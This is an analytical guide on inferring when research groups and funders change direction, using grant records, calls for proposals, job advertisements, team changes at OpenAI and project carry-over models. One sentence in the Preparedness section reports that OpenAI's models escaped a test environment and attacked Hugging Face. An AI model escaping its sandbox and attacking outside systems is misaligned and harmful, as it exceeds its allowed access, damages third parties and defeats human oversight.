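| 20 August | Preprint | The paper was complete |

The group tested GPT-5.5 between 24 April and 18 June, a range of 55 days, and may have tested the three older models earlier. It ran the appendix tests between 9 and 22 July. An observer who used only the newest model and the preprint date would have placed all the experiments between 9 July and 20 August, after the main experiment had ended.

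The project began no later than 30 March, 143 days before the preprint. It probably began earlier, since someone had to design the trial and write the code in the first commit. According to the acknowledgements, the first author held a fellowship from 2 March to 22 May, which makes a start in early March plausible but doesn't prove it.

The group normally decides to take up the topic earlier still, because it must choose a question and find someone to work on it. It therefore made the decision by 30 March at the latest, unless the fellow was only trying out an idea that the group adopted later. To establish the earliest possible date for the decision, the observer needs evidence from outside the paper and its repository, such as a dated statement that the group still intended to work on something else.

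## Reading grant records and calls for proposals

Grants can supply some outside evidence of research decisions. A researcher usually has to describe a project to a funder before starting it, and a funder that invites proposals on a topic has already chosen the topic. But the records of a single grant can contain eight dates, which depend on different people.

| Date | Whose choice it mainly reflects |
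|---|---|
| Call for proposals published | The funder's choice of topics |
| Application sent | The researcher's choice of project |
| Decision | The funder's choice among the projects researchers proposed |
| Payment | Neither; it depends on legal checks and bank transfers |
| Database entry | Neither; it depends on the funder's publishing routine |
| Project start | The researcher's, once money and staff are in place |
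| Project end | Both, since they usually agree the length in advance |
| Papers | The researcher's, subject to deadlines and review |

The call for proposals is the place to start when dating a funder's interest in a topic. The application is the best guide to when a researcher took it up, but funders seldom publish applications. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH), and had to obtain about 5,700 of them confidentially from two universities. For most grants, outsiders see only the call, the database entry and the papers, and have to estimate the other dates.

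Some funders let applicants choose the topic, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does for the project grants examined in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020). If those awards shift towards a new topic, researchers probably moved first and reviewers then approved their proposals, whereas a shift that follows a call on a named topic began with the funder.

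### The 2025 call for technical AI safety research

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large philanthropic funder, opened a call for technical AI safety research on 6 February 2025. It planned to award roughly $40 million over the next five months, across 21 research areas. In the *Request for Proposals*, staff starred the topics they most wanted to fund and put a dagger beside those that would face a high bar.

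The funder chose these topics no later than the launch date. For example, staff wanted work on finding features in neural networks to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, and they held that view by 6 February, probably for some time before. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a research fellowship with the funder's technical team, notes that writing one section of a call usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders. A topic's absence from the call is weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

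Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send a full proposal and aimed to decide roughly two months after receiving it. Legal checks had to come before payment. Projects would typically last six months to two years. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that public database entries typically appear within a few months of the grant. Staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first, and in rare cases they keep it private.

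The table follows an application sent on the closing date, 15 April 2025.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Call published | Known |
| 15 April 2025 | Expression of interest sent | Chosen for the example |
| 29 April 2025 | Invitation to send a full proposal | Assumption: the funder takes its full two weeks |
| 27 May 2025 | Full proposal sent | Assumption: the applicant needs four weeks |
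| 27 July 2025 | Decision | Assumption: the funder takes exactly two months |
| 24 August 2025 | Payment | Assumption: legal checks and the transfer take four weeks |
| 1 September 2025 | Project start | Assumption: the team is ready and waits for the money |
| 27 October 2025 | Database entry | Assumption: "a few months" means three, counted from the decision |
| 28 February 2026 to 31 August 2027 | Project end | Assumption: the project lasts between six months and two years |
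| 24 September 2026 | First conference acceptance | Assumption: a six-month project, sent to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 and accepted |

The database entry appears 263 days after the call, so an observer who used it to date the funder's interest in the topic would place that interest that much too late. An observer who waited for the NeurIPS decision would be 595 days late, although a preprint could appear sooner.

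The least certain assumptions are how long the applicant spent on the full proposal and what "a few months" means. If the proposal took one to eight weeks, the decision fell between 6 July and 24 August. An entry two to four months after the decision would then have appeared between 6 September and 24 December.

An observer who knows only that an entry first appeared on 27 October can use the same ranges to work backwards. Subtracting two to four months puts the decision between 27 June and 27 August. Allowing for the earlier steps puts the expression of interest between 16 February and 6 June. The call closed on 15 April, so the researcher had chosen the project by then unless the application was late.

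Open Philanthropy judged applications as they arrived, which spread the awards over many months. Under the same assumptions, someone who applied on the first day would have received a decision on 20 May. The form stayed open until 15 July for resubmissions and a few late applicants, though the funder warned that these replies would be slower. A late applicant would have heard around 26 October at the earliest, and the database entry would have followed in late January 2026. That entry might look like new interest in the topic, though the funder had published its choice almost a year earlier.

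A university may announce a grant before the funder lists it. TDAI, a data research institute at Ohio State University, announced on 5 September 2025 that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants from the call (TDAI, 2025). The announcement came 40 days after the decision in the example and 52 days before the database entry.

Other funders announce awards in one batch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a funding programme, in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants refine their plans, so the funded projects partly reflect AISI's views. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* then named all the winners at once. A count of new alignment grants would jump by 60 that day, although the researchers had their ideas at different times.

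Funders can pay out grants before announcing them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $6.15 million of the money recommended in that round had already gone out through "speculation grants", which the fund awards ahead of the main recommendations. An observer who dated the funding from the announcement would date those projects too late.

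The end of a call is harder to interpret than its start. Coefficient Giving closed a separate call on AI governance on 25 January 2026, but expected its giving in that area to keep growing. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. MATS says the technical team does something similar by pitching neglected work to potential grantees. No call precedes a grant that begins this way, so the first public trace may be the database entry.

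### How long funders take to decide

Manifund's *Find funding, fast* notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide and others take days. Public funders are often slower still. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, took a median of 194.5 days to decide on applicant-led proposals in 2025–26 and 127 days on targeted ones, according to UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026).

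Manifund, a charity that gives individual "regrantors" budgets to award, can be much faster. It reports that one of its AI safety regrantors has made decisions in under a week, and that it can then wire the money in under three days. These figures come from a post promoting a new fund and describe what is possible, whereas UKRI's are medians. If one researcher applied to Manifund and another to UKRI on 1 March 2026, the first could have the money by 11 March, while the second would hear a decision around 11 September at UKRI's median speed for applicant-led work.

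A median response time can also hide long waits. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants and in recent years mostly supported work on AI risk, had a median of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole life to that point, and says a few applicants waited a very long time. An observer working back from one of its awards should allow for much more than 29 days.

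Decision times can change too. UKRI aims to reduce its median decision times to 180 and 120 days by April 2027, and to 90 and 60 days by 2031. In October 2026 it began reforms that include wider use of a system in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot of that system shortened the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

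Faster decisions would temporarily increase the number of decisions on record. If applicant-led proposals keep arriving at a steady rate while the typical wait falls from 194.5 to 90 days, UKRI will decide on roughly 104 extra days' worth of proposals during the change. Awards would also rise if the budget allowed, even with no change in researchers' interests.

### New awards move before total spending

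Multi-year grants slow the effect of a funder's decisions on its total spending. Suppose a funder supports 30 teams with three-year grants of $100,000 a year. Ten grants expire at the end of each year and the funder renews or replaces them all, so it spends $3 million a year. In late 2026 it decides to halve its support for the topic, and from 2027 it awards only five grants a year.

| Year | New or renewed grants | Grants running | Spending |
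|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 30 | $3.0 million |
| 2027 | 5 | 25 | $2.5 million |
| 2028 | 5 | 20 | $2.0 million |
| 2029 | 5 | 15 | $1.5 million |

New awards halve in 2027, but spending falls by only 17 percent that year and doesn't halve until 2029. If the funder had stopped making awards altogether, it would still have been paying for ten grants in 2028.

The relationship is simple to write down. If the funder makes N(t) three-year awards in year t, and each pays an amount a per year, then:

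spending in year t = a × [N(t) + N(t−1) + N(t−2)]

change in spending from year t−1 to year t = a × [N(t) − N(t−3)]

The second line follows because the awards from the two years in between appear in both totals and cancel out. The change in spending therefore depends only on the difference between this year's awards and those of three years ago. Spending can fall because an unusually large group of old grants has ended, even if the funder is making as many awards as it did last year.

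An observer needs to know what the amounts in a grant database represent before adding them up. Open Philanthropy listed a four-year award of about $5.4 million to the University of Oxford as a single grant. Adding up such amounts by award date measures new commitments, which change sooner than spending does.

A single large award can distort dollar totals. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, and it followed the merger of the research organisation Timaeus with another called Resolution. That is four times what the funder planned to spend on the whole 2025 technical call. Counting grants avoids this problem but can undercount them, since Coefficient Giving groups some similar grants in one entry. Open Philanthropy, for instance, listed two earlier grants to Timaeus together, with a total of $1,557,000. Looking at both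 the number and the value of grants is safer.

New awards can also fall for administrative reasons. EA Funds, which runs several small charitable funds, paused grantmaking from 1 June to 31 July 2025. Its Animal Welfare Fund then reported a lower volume of grants in the third quarter. In early 2026 one of UKRI's research councils halted its applicant-led funding during a change of funding model, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*. UKRI warns that year-to-year changes in its figures may reflect timing.

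A general pause affects every topic the funder supports, so it is a less likely explanation when one topic's share of new awards falls while the other topics hold steady. Figures for the latest months call for particular caution because some entries will still be missing.

### Renewals, exit grants and general support

A missing renewal can help to date a funder's departure, because the end of the old grant indicates when to expect a new one. Suppose a grant ended on 30 June 2026, and the funder usually renews on time and publishes new grants within four months. If no renewal has appeared by December, the funder probably decided against one by the end of June, though the grantee may not have asked for one.

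Funders that decide to stop supporting a grantee sometimes make an exit grant, a final award that gives the grantee time to find other money. In a database, an exit grant looks like an ordinary renewal unless it is described as final. An observer who counts it as a renewal will date the funder's departure too late. Signs of an exit grant include a shorter term than before, a smaller amount, and a description that mentions a transition.

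A fund that is closing can also keep making awards. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided in 2026 to wind it up. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* allocates about $2.8 million to existing applications and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. Much of the larger sum was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share project costs. Some of the old fund's last awards may therefore appear only in another organisation's records.

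When the old fund closed, some of its managers planned to go on funding AI safety elsewhere, and the reasons given for closing included competing work and the legal difficulty of unusual grants. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, covers many of the same areas. Someone following only the old fund's entries would see its AI grants stop and might wrongly conclude that its managers had lost interest in the subject. EA Funds plans to list its public grants in the existing database and include the private ones in the totals of regular reports, which would at least let outsiders see how much the database omits.

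General support is harder to trace because it pays for all of an organisation's work. One entry shown with Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a grant of $600,000 over three years to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, for general support. GovAI could drop one project and begin another during those three years without any new grant record. Similarly, the two grants to Timaeus were for operating expenses. If a funder renews such a grant, it suggests that the funder still has confidence in the organisation, but it is weak evidence about any one line of research.

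Project grants often leave room for changes as well. A researcher may find that the original method doesn't work, or that someone else has answered the question. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered new academic laboratories start-up packages that could pay for research the lab leaders had not yet planned. A grant description records what the applicant intended at the time, so the observer needs later papers or code to find out what the team did.

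### When the papers appear

Papers from a grant appear over many years. Qian and colleagues linked US federal grants to the papers that acknowledged them. For grants starting in 2011, 2015 and 2020, the average number of papers per grant rose quickly, peaked about two to four years after the start, then declined. The researchers also followed the 2011 grants for 14 years to measure how long each took to produce half of its papers.

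| Share of 2011 grants with at least half their papers published | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | About 35 percent | About 25 percent |
| Within two years | About half | About a third |

Some of the earliest papers probably report work that began before the grant. Björk and Solomon found an average journal delay of about a year, and at that delay, a paper published in a grant's first year was submitted before the grant started. The researchers may have acknowledged the new grant while finishing an old project, so early papers that acknowledge a grant are poor evidence of a new direction. Grants that produce only one or two papers can also reach the halfway mark very early, which helps reconcile these shares with a later peak in the average.

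When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, Qian and colleagues counted only the published one, so their peak is later than if they had dated papers by first appearance. For grants from the 2025 AI safety call that started that September, a two-to-four-year lag would put the peak between 2027 and 2029. The real peak will probably come sooner, because the projects are short and many AI researchers post preprints.

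The Swiss study is better evidence of how much a grant increases publications than of when the increase appears. Heyard and Hottenrott followed 8,793 researchers between 2005 and 2019. They matched grant winners with unsuccessful applicants in the same field and year whose proposals had similar scores. The winners published about one extra article in each of the three years after funding, and the gain in preprints was already present in the first year.

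But Heyard and Hottenrott treated every year of a grant as a funded year, so the first year "after funding" could follow the grant's second or third year. Their results show a lasting gain, but not how soon after an award it begins. They expected a delay because new projects must first train staff and set up equipment.

The paper's figure of about one additional preprint in the following year also needs correcting, because it treats a ratio of about 1.05 as a number of preprints. The paper's regression model gives a more plausible increase of 30 percent, or roughly one extra preprint every eight years, since researchers in the sample averaged only 0.4 preprints a year. Preprint counts from a few Swiss grant winners would have been too small to show when their funding began.

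The gain in articles is also modest. In the same model, an average researcher published 5.6 articles a year with a grant and 4.64 without one. So about five in six of a grant winner's articles would have appeared anyway, and many may concern older interests. An observer can find the work a grant paid for by looking for papers that acknowledge it and then checking when their experiments took place.

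## Reading job advertisements and team changes

A new grant often pays for new staff, and an advertisement for them may appear before any of the work is published. A company that funds research from its own revenue may leave no grant records at all, so advertisements and team changes can be the earliest public signs of a new direction there. Both can mislead, because employers advertise posts they don't fill and move people without advertising.

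### From an approved post to a first paper

Suppose a laboratory decides to take up a new topic and needs a researcher it doesn't have. A manager approves the position, the laboratory advertises it, and candidates apply and interview. One accepts an offer, works out a notice period, starts, and some months later posts a first paper. The advertisement appears before the new work but after the decision, because the laboratory had to choose the topic and find the money before it could describe the position.

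How long posts stay vacant is the only part of this sequence with good measurements. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) uses a monthly US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces. Employers report how many posts were vacant on the last business day of the month and how many people they hired that month, but not how long each vacancy lasted. Davis and colleagues therefore modelled hiring day by day, assuming that each day an employer fills a fixed fraction of its open posts, a few others lapse, and new ones open. For 2001 to 2006, the fraction that fits the monthly totals was 5 percent a day, so the average vacancy lasted 1/0.05, or 20 working days.

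For the economy as a whole, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

mean vacancy duration in working days = 26 × (vacancies at month's end ÷ hires during the month)

The 26 is the average number of days in a month, excluding Sundays and major holidays. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2026 show 7,594,000 vacancies and 5,170,000 hires, which gives 38 working days, or a little over six weeks. That is nearly twice the average for 2001 to 2006.

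Neither figure is specific to research posts. The closest category in the 2013 study is the information industry, which includes software publishers. Its vacancies lasted 32 working days, 1.6 times the overall average. Vacancies at workplaces with 5,000 or more staff lasted 38.9 working days. If those ratios still hold, the 2026 figures would be about 61 and 74 working days. Fast-growing employers fill posts much sooner. Workplaces that grew by about 5 percent in a month filled 9 percent of their vacancies a day, so their vacancies lasted 11 working days on average. A young laboratory that is expanding quickly may therefore hire faster than the table suggests.

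| Stage | Shorter case (months) | Longer case (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to advertisement | 0.5 | 2 | Assumption |
| Advertisement to accepted offer, including interviews | 1.5 | 2.9 | Estimate from survey data: all US employers, then the largest workplaces |
| Notice period | 1 | 3 | Assumption |
| Start of work to first preprint | 4 | 9 | Assumption |
| Total | 7.0 | 16.9 | |

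Data exist for only one stage, which accounts for about a fifth of the total. Those data match research hiring only loosely, because the survey leaves out jobs that start more than 30 days ahead, as many research posts do.

On these figures, a laboratory that first advertised a post on 1 March 2026 would have approved it between 1 January and mid-February, and would have chosen the topic by then. The recruit's first preprint would appear between mid-September 2026 and late May 2027, or later if the recruit was still finishing papers for a previous employer.

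### Advertisements that date nothing

Some laboratories keep an advertisement for a "research scientist" open all year and decide later which team a good applicant should join. Such an advertisement doesn't show when a research decision was made, and its generic title doesn't identify the topic. But if the laboratory changes the text to ask for experience with a particular method, someone there had chosen that method by the day of the change.

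Employers may repost an old vacancy with a new date, so the observer should compare the text and any reference number with earlier versions and keep the earliest date.

The removal of an advertisement is weaker evidence than its appearance, because the employer may have filled the post, cancelled it, or let the listing expire. In a hiring freeze, an employer may take down every advertisement or leave them all up while hiring nobody. A freeze affects every topic, so an observer can check for one by seeing whether the laboratory's other teams are still recruiting. Advertisements can also outlast the vacancy, because many run for a fixed period and recruiters generally don't delete them early. A recruitment specialist quoted by SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, suspects that outdated listings are a main cause of apparently fake jobs.

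Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. In a 2024 report by the résumé company MyPerfectResume, cited by Fortune (2026), about 81 percent of recruiters said their employer posted jobs that didn't exist or that it had already filled. ABA Journal cites a survey in which 40 percent of employers had posted jobs in 2024 that they didn't intend to fill. These are shares of recruiters and employers, not of advertisements, so an employer with one such listing among hundreds counts the same as one with many. ABA Journal also describes a 2025 survey in which one in four employers did not plan to fill an advertised job for at least three months. Such an advertisement would appear well before the new work began.

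Studies that count the advertisements themselves have problems too. Clarify Capital, a business lender, collected 176,268 Indeed job listings in February 2026 for *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market*. It flagged those at least 30 days old, about one in seven, as potential "ghost jobs". But a listing's age is poor evidence of whether the employer intends to hire. If genuine vacancies last 20 working days on average and have a constant daily chance of being filled, about a quarter of those open at any moment will be more than 30 days old. If they last 38 working days on average, about half will be. The study flagged a smaller share than either estimate, perhaps because employers repost old vacancies or because listings expire.

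MyPerfectResume's 2025 estimate has a more basic error. *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* (Shibu, 2025) reports the company's conclusion that nearly one in three US job postings go nowhere. According to *Millions Of “Ghost Jobs” Haunt The U.S. Labor Market* (Allwork.Space, 2025), employers had 7.4 million openings in June 2025 and hired 5.2 million people, leaving 2.2 million ghost jobs. But openings are counted on one day, while hires are added up over a month. The same gap would appear if employers filled every vacancy after an average of 37 working days. Between 2001 and 2006, monthly hires exceeded openings, so the same subtraction would have given a negative number of ghost jobs.

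JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* cites two more plausible figures. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, reported in 2025 that employers never fill 18 to 22 percent of the jobs they post in a given quarter. Hunter Ng analysed 270,000 interview reviews on the employer-review site Glassdoor and put the share of ghost jobs at up to 21 percent, with the highest rates in specialised sectors and at employers with 1,001 to 5,000 people.

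If one advertisement in five comes to nothing, several specific advertisements for the same new team are much better evidence than one. If advertisements fail independently, the chance that three all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The real chance is higher, because a hiring freeze or a change of plan would stop all three together.

### Staff who move without an advertisement

A laboratory may also have no reason to advertise if it starts new work with people it already employs. The US survey excludes posts open only to internal transfers, so its vacancy figures miss these moves. Employers can also hire outsiders without advertising. Davis and colleagues found that 42 percent of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. Some of those posts opened and closed within the month, but *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009),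 the working-paper version, estimates that more than one hire in six involved no vacancy under the survey's definition.

Internal team changes can leave little public evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the leader of the company's mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, but the company did not announce the team's end. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees to other teams, so the public record dates the team's end only to within some weeks, though it dates the start to the day.

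Team pages and professional profiles often record such moves late. Keeping a team page current is rarely anyone's main job, and people tend to put off editing their profiles until they want a new job or have settled into one. A profile updated late can still be useful, because the person may enter the true starting month.

Archived copies help to establish when a page changed. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages, though at irregular intervals. Suppose a copy from 3 March 2026 lists a researcher in a laboratory's interpretability team, and the next copy, from 20 June, lists her in a different team. The page was edited at some point in the 109 days between those copies. The researcher had moved by 20 June, unless the laboratory posted the change in advance. But she may have moved before 3 March, because the older copy could already have been out of date.

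The earliest possible date for her move therefore has to come from a source that was accurate when it appeared. If she wrote on 14 April that she worked in the interpretability team, the range narrows to the 67 days between then and 20 June. Other edits to the page also help. If the laboratory added two recruits in February and didn't change her entry, someone was maintaining the page, so her listing in March is more credible. If the whole staff list disappears at once, a new website is a more likely cause than a team change.

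### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. According to Lawfare, the team was to solve the alignment problem before a highly dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived, and OpenAI publicly pledged it 20 percent of its computing resources. OpenAI's own wording was narrower, promising 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Outsiders therefore could not have told within a few months whether it was keeping the promise.

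The team lasted about ten months. OpenAI wound it down in May 2024 after Leike left, and Fame Systems recounts his criticism that the company was neglecting safety. Leike wrote that month that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power over the previous few months. By his account, the shortage occurred in early 2024, some months before the public learned that the team had ended. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members across its research groups to help it meet its safety goals.

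Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, placed the change earlier still. He told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and soon reinstated him. Three board members focused on the safety of advanced AI, including Sutskever, lost their seats at that time. Kokotajlo said that people working mainly on this kind of safety were being "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was recalling these events in August 2024, and he acknowledged having no access to what happened behind the scenes.

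Sutskever publicly lost his board seat six months before the team ended, but this followed a dispute over Altman's leadership and was weak evidence about the team's future. The team's shortage of computing power was better evidence, but outsiders heard of it from Leike only as he left. Neither is enough to establish when OpenAI decided to dissolve the team. OpenAI may have decided only when Leike and Sutskever left, even if it had for months given the team less computing power than the team wanted.

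### Preparedness, 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed the company's models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. Dylan Scandinaro became its head in February 2026. The first reported sign of a wider change came on 11 July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that one executive would lead both.

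By 17 August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Outsiders learned of the change up to 17 days after it happened, and 37 days after the first reports of the merger. OpenAI had made no announcement. On 18 August, a spokesperson told the news site The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and that in both accounts senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The dispute is over whether a team still exists once its work has been divided among other teams. An observer can avoid this dispute by recording when the work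 was divided.

The two sides also explain the change differently. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". An unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. This remark is weaker evidence than Leike's account of his own team, because readers cannot tell who the source was or how close they were to the work.

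Departures were a poor guide to the date of the decision. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people with safety or ethics roles who had left by mid-August, but the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving at about the same time. An observer counting exits could not have distinguished a decision about safety research from a general change of leadership before the company's stock market listing. Job advertisements would not have helped either, because the work went to existing staff and nobody appears to have lost a job.

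OpenAI probably decided between February and the end of July 2026 to divide the team's work. The February date is a rough estimate based on Scandinaro's appointment, since a company is unlikely to appoint a new head for a team it has already decided to break up. CTech reports that the team ended days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least part of the reorganisation probably came before that disclosure, because the merger of safety and research was already public on 11 July, though managers may have known of the incident before it was disclosed.

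## Allowing for projects that continue after a decision

When a company breaks up a research team, or a group drops a method, the people involved usually have work in progress. Some of that work continues, and papers on the old topic can keep appearing for more than a year.

### Why old work continues

Often a paper is nearly done, and another month of writing will turn eight months of experiments into a publication. A co-author elsewhere may also need the paper for a job application, and a funder partway through a multi-year award may expect the results it paid for. Doctoral students are especially hard to move to a new project, because a thesis needs several connected chapters and a third-year student can't easily replace the first two.

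Work on software can continue after all of these commitments end. Outside users report faults and want versions that work with newer models, so a group may keep releasing tools for a method it no longer prioritises, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders. A maintenance release is therefore weak evidence that a group still does research on the method.

Learning a new area is also difficult. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 25 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2015 in *The pivot penalty in research*. Papers close to their authors' earlier work were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for papers furthest from it (Physics World, *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 2025). Part of the gap may have other causes. An evaluator of an earlier version suggested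 the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025).

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that changing discipline also put applicants to doctoral programmes at a disadvantage, even though they did not yet have a reputation or a network to lose. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, which suggests that a group can enter an area more easily with a collaborator who already works there. Moving from one interpretability method to another should be much easier than changing discipline.

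### Work left and work already done

Finishing an old project can be the right choice. Suppose a paper on the new topic takes nine months, so a month spent there produces a ninth of a paper. Suppose also that negative results have cut the value of an old-topic paper to 40 percent of a new one. Finishing is then worthwhile when:

months of work left ÷ 9 < 0.4

That means finishing any project with less than 3.6 months to go. The months already spent don't count, because the researcher can't get them back. Carrying on with six months left because of the effort so far is the sunk-cost error. The effort of learning the new topic doesn't count either, since it's needed whether the researcher moves now or in three months. It may be a reason never to move, but it's a poor reason to finish the current project first.

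A single finished paper is rarely enough to tell whether researchers continued a project because little work remained or because they had already put so much into it. Among projects of equal total length, the oldest have the least work left, so researchers would finish those for either reason. Projects that have overrun are more informative. If one has taken 18 months and still needs eight more, a researcher who considers only the remaining work would drop it under the rule above, while one swayed by past effort might keep going.

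The cleanest test would vary past spending and keep everything else the same. Arkes and Blumer (1985) did this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* by arranging discounts for randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same tickets.

No laboratory assigns past effort at random, so an outsider must rely on weaker evidence. Code histories and dated plans can show how much work remained on the decision date. A group that cuts a planned conference paper down to a forum post is probably trying to save time. If it adds experiments or asks for a renewal, sunk costs may be the reason, but its members may also still believe in the method.

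An observer trying to date a group's decision to leave a topic can learn more from when each project started than from the group's motive. A substantial project that began after the supposed decision date isn't carry-over. Either the group decided later than the observer thought, or it never meant to leave the topic completely.

### Twelve researchers leave a topic

Suppose a laboratory has twelve researchers on one topic, each working alone on a nine-month project that leads to one paper. The projects start at even intervals, so one ends every 0.75 months. The laboratory decides to switch topics but lets everyone finish their current project first.

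researchers moved after t months = 12 × t ÷ 9, for t up to 9

Four researchers have moved off the old topic three months after the decision, eight after six months and all twelve after nine. Together they put 58.5 months of work into the old topic in that time, an average of almost five months each.

If papers appear four months after the work ends, the last one on the old topic comes out 13 months after the decision. Until then, the laboratory keeps publishing four papers on that topic every three months, as it did before the decision. The first six come from projects that had ended by the decision date, and the next twelve from projects that continued after it. The first researcher to move begins a nine-month project on the new topic 0.75 months after the decision and publishes it at 13.75 months. To an outsider, the laboratory seems to change topic all at once, more than a year after the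 decision, although its staff moved one by one over the first nine months.

If the laboratory cancels half of the projects on the day of the decision, the effect on its papers depends on which ones it cancels. The table shows the number of papers on the old topic.

| Months after the decision | Nothing cancelled | Every second project cancelled | Six newest projects cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
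| 3 to 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 to 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the laboratory lists its projects by completion date and cancels every second one, six people move at once and a total of eight have moved after three months. Papers on the old topic become less frequent after month 4, but the last appears at month 13. If the laboratory instead cancels the six newest projects, ten people have moved after three months, and papers on the old topic continue at the full rate until they stop at month 8.5. A laboratory that followed the 3.6-month rule would cancel eight projects and publish its last paper on the old topic at month 7.

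Cancelling projects barely speeds up the first paper on the new topic. The six people who move immediately still need nine months of work and four months to publish, so their papers appear at month 13, about three weeks earlier than without cancellations. When the laboratory cancels the newest projects, it publishes nothing between months 8.5 and 13. A gap like that is a sign that a group stopped work early, though staff departures could also cause one.

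If publication takes four months and work on existing projects continues for up to nine months after a decision, the decision came between 4 and 13 months before the last paper on the old topic. Evidence that the group let everyone finish their projects would suggest a date closer to 13 months before.

Real projects vary in length, which makes the carry-over longer. For a decision on a random day, when people go straight from one project to the next:

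average time left = average of (project length)² ÷ (2 × average project length)

With nine-month projects, this gives 81 ÷ 18, or 4.5 months. The figure in the example was slightly higher because one project had just begun. If half of the projects take three months and half take 15, the average length is still nine months, but the average time left rises to 117 ÷ 18, or 6.5 months. Longer projects carry more weight in this average, as longer gaps between conference deadlines did earlier. The last paper could then appear 19 months after the decision.

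### How researchers respond to retractions

Hill and colleagues studied how researchers in other sciences changed direction after 13,455 retractions, in which journals formally warned readers not to rely on a published paper. They compared researchers who had cited the retracted work with matched controls, measuring how far each group's new papers departed from its earlier ones. Researchers change topics all the time, so movement beyond that of the controls is more likely to be a response to the retraction.

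The measure of distance uses the journals that a paper cites:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the paper's cited journals and those in the author's earlier work

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two mixes of journals are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose 80 percent of an author's earlier references were to journal A and 20 percent to journal B. A new paper that splits its references evenly between A and B has a distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.14, one that cites only journal B has a distance of 0.76, and one that cites only other journals has a distance of 1.

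After a retraction, researchers who had cited the work shifted topic 2.5 percent more than the controls, and those who had cited it repeatedly shifted 3.7 percent more. If the controls' average distance were 0.40, the citing researchers' average would be 0.41. That average could reflect a slight change by everyone, or one researcher in twenty shifting 50 percent further while the rest shifted no more than the controls. Many people cite a paper only in passing and have no reason to change topic when a journal retracts it, which may be why the effect was larger among repeat citers.

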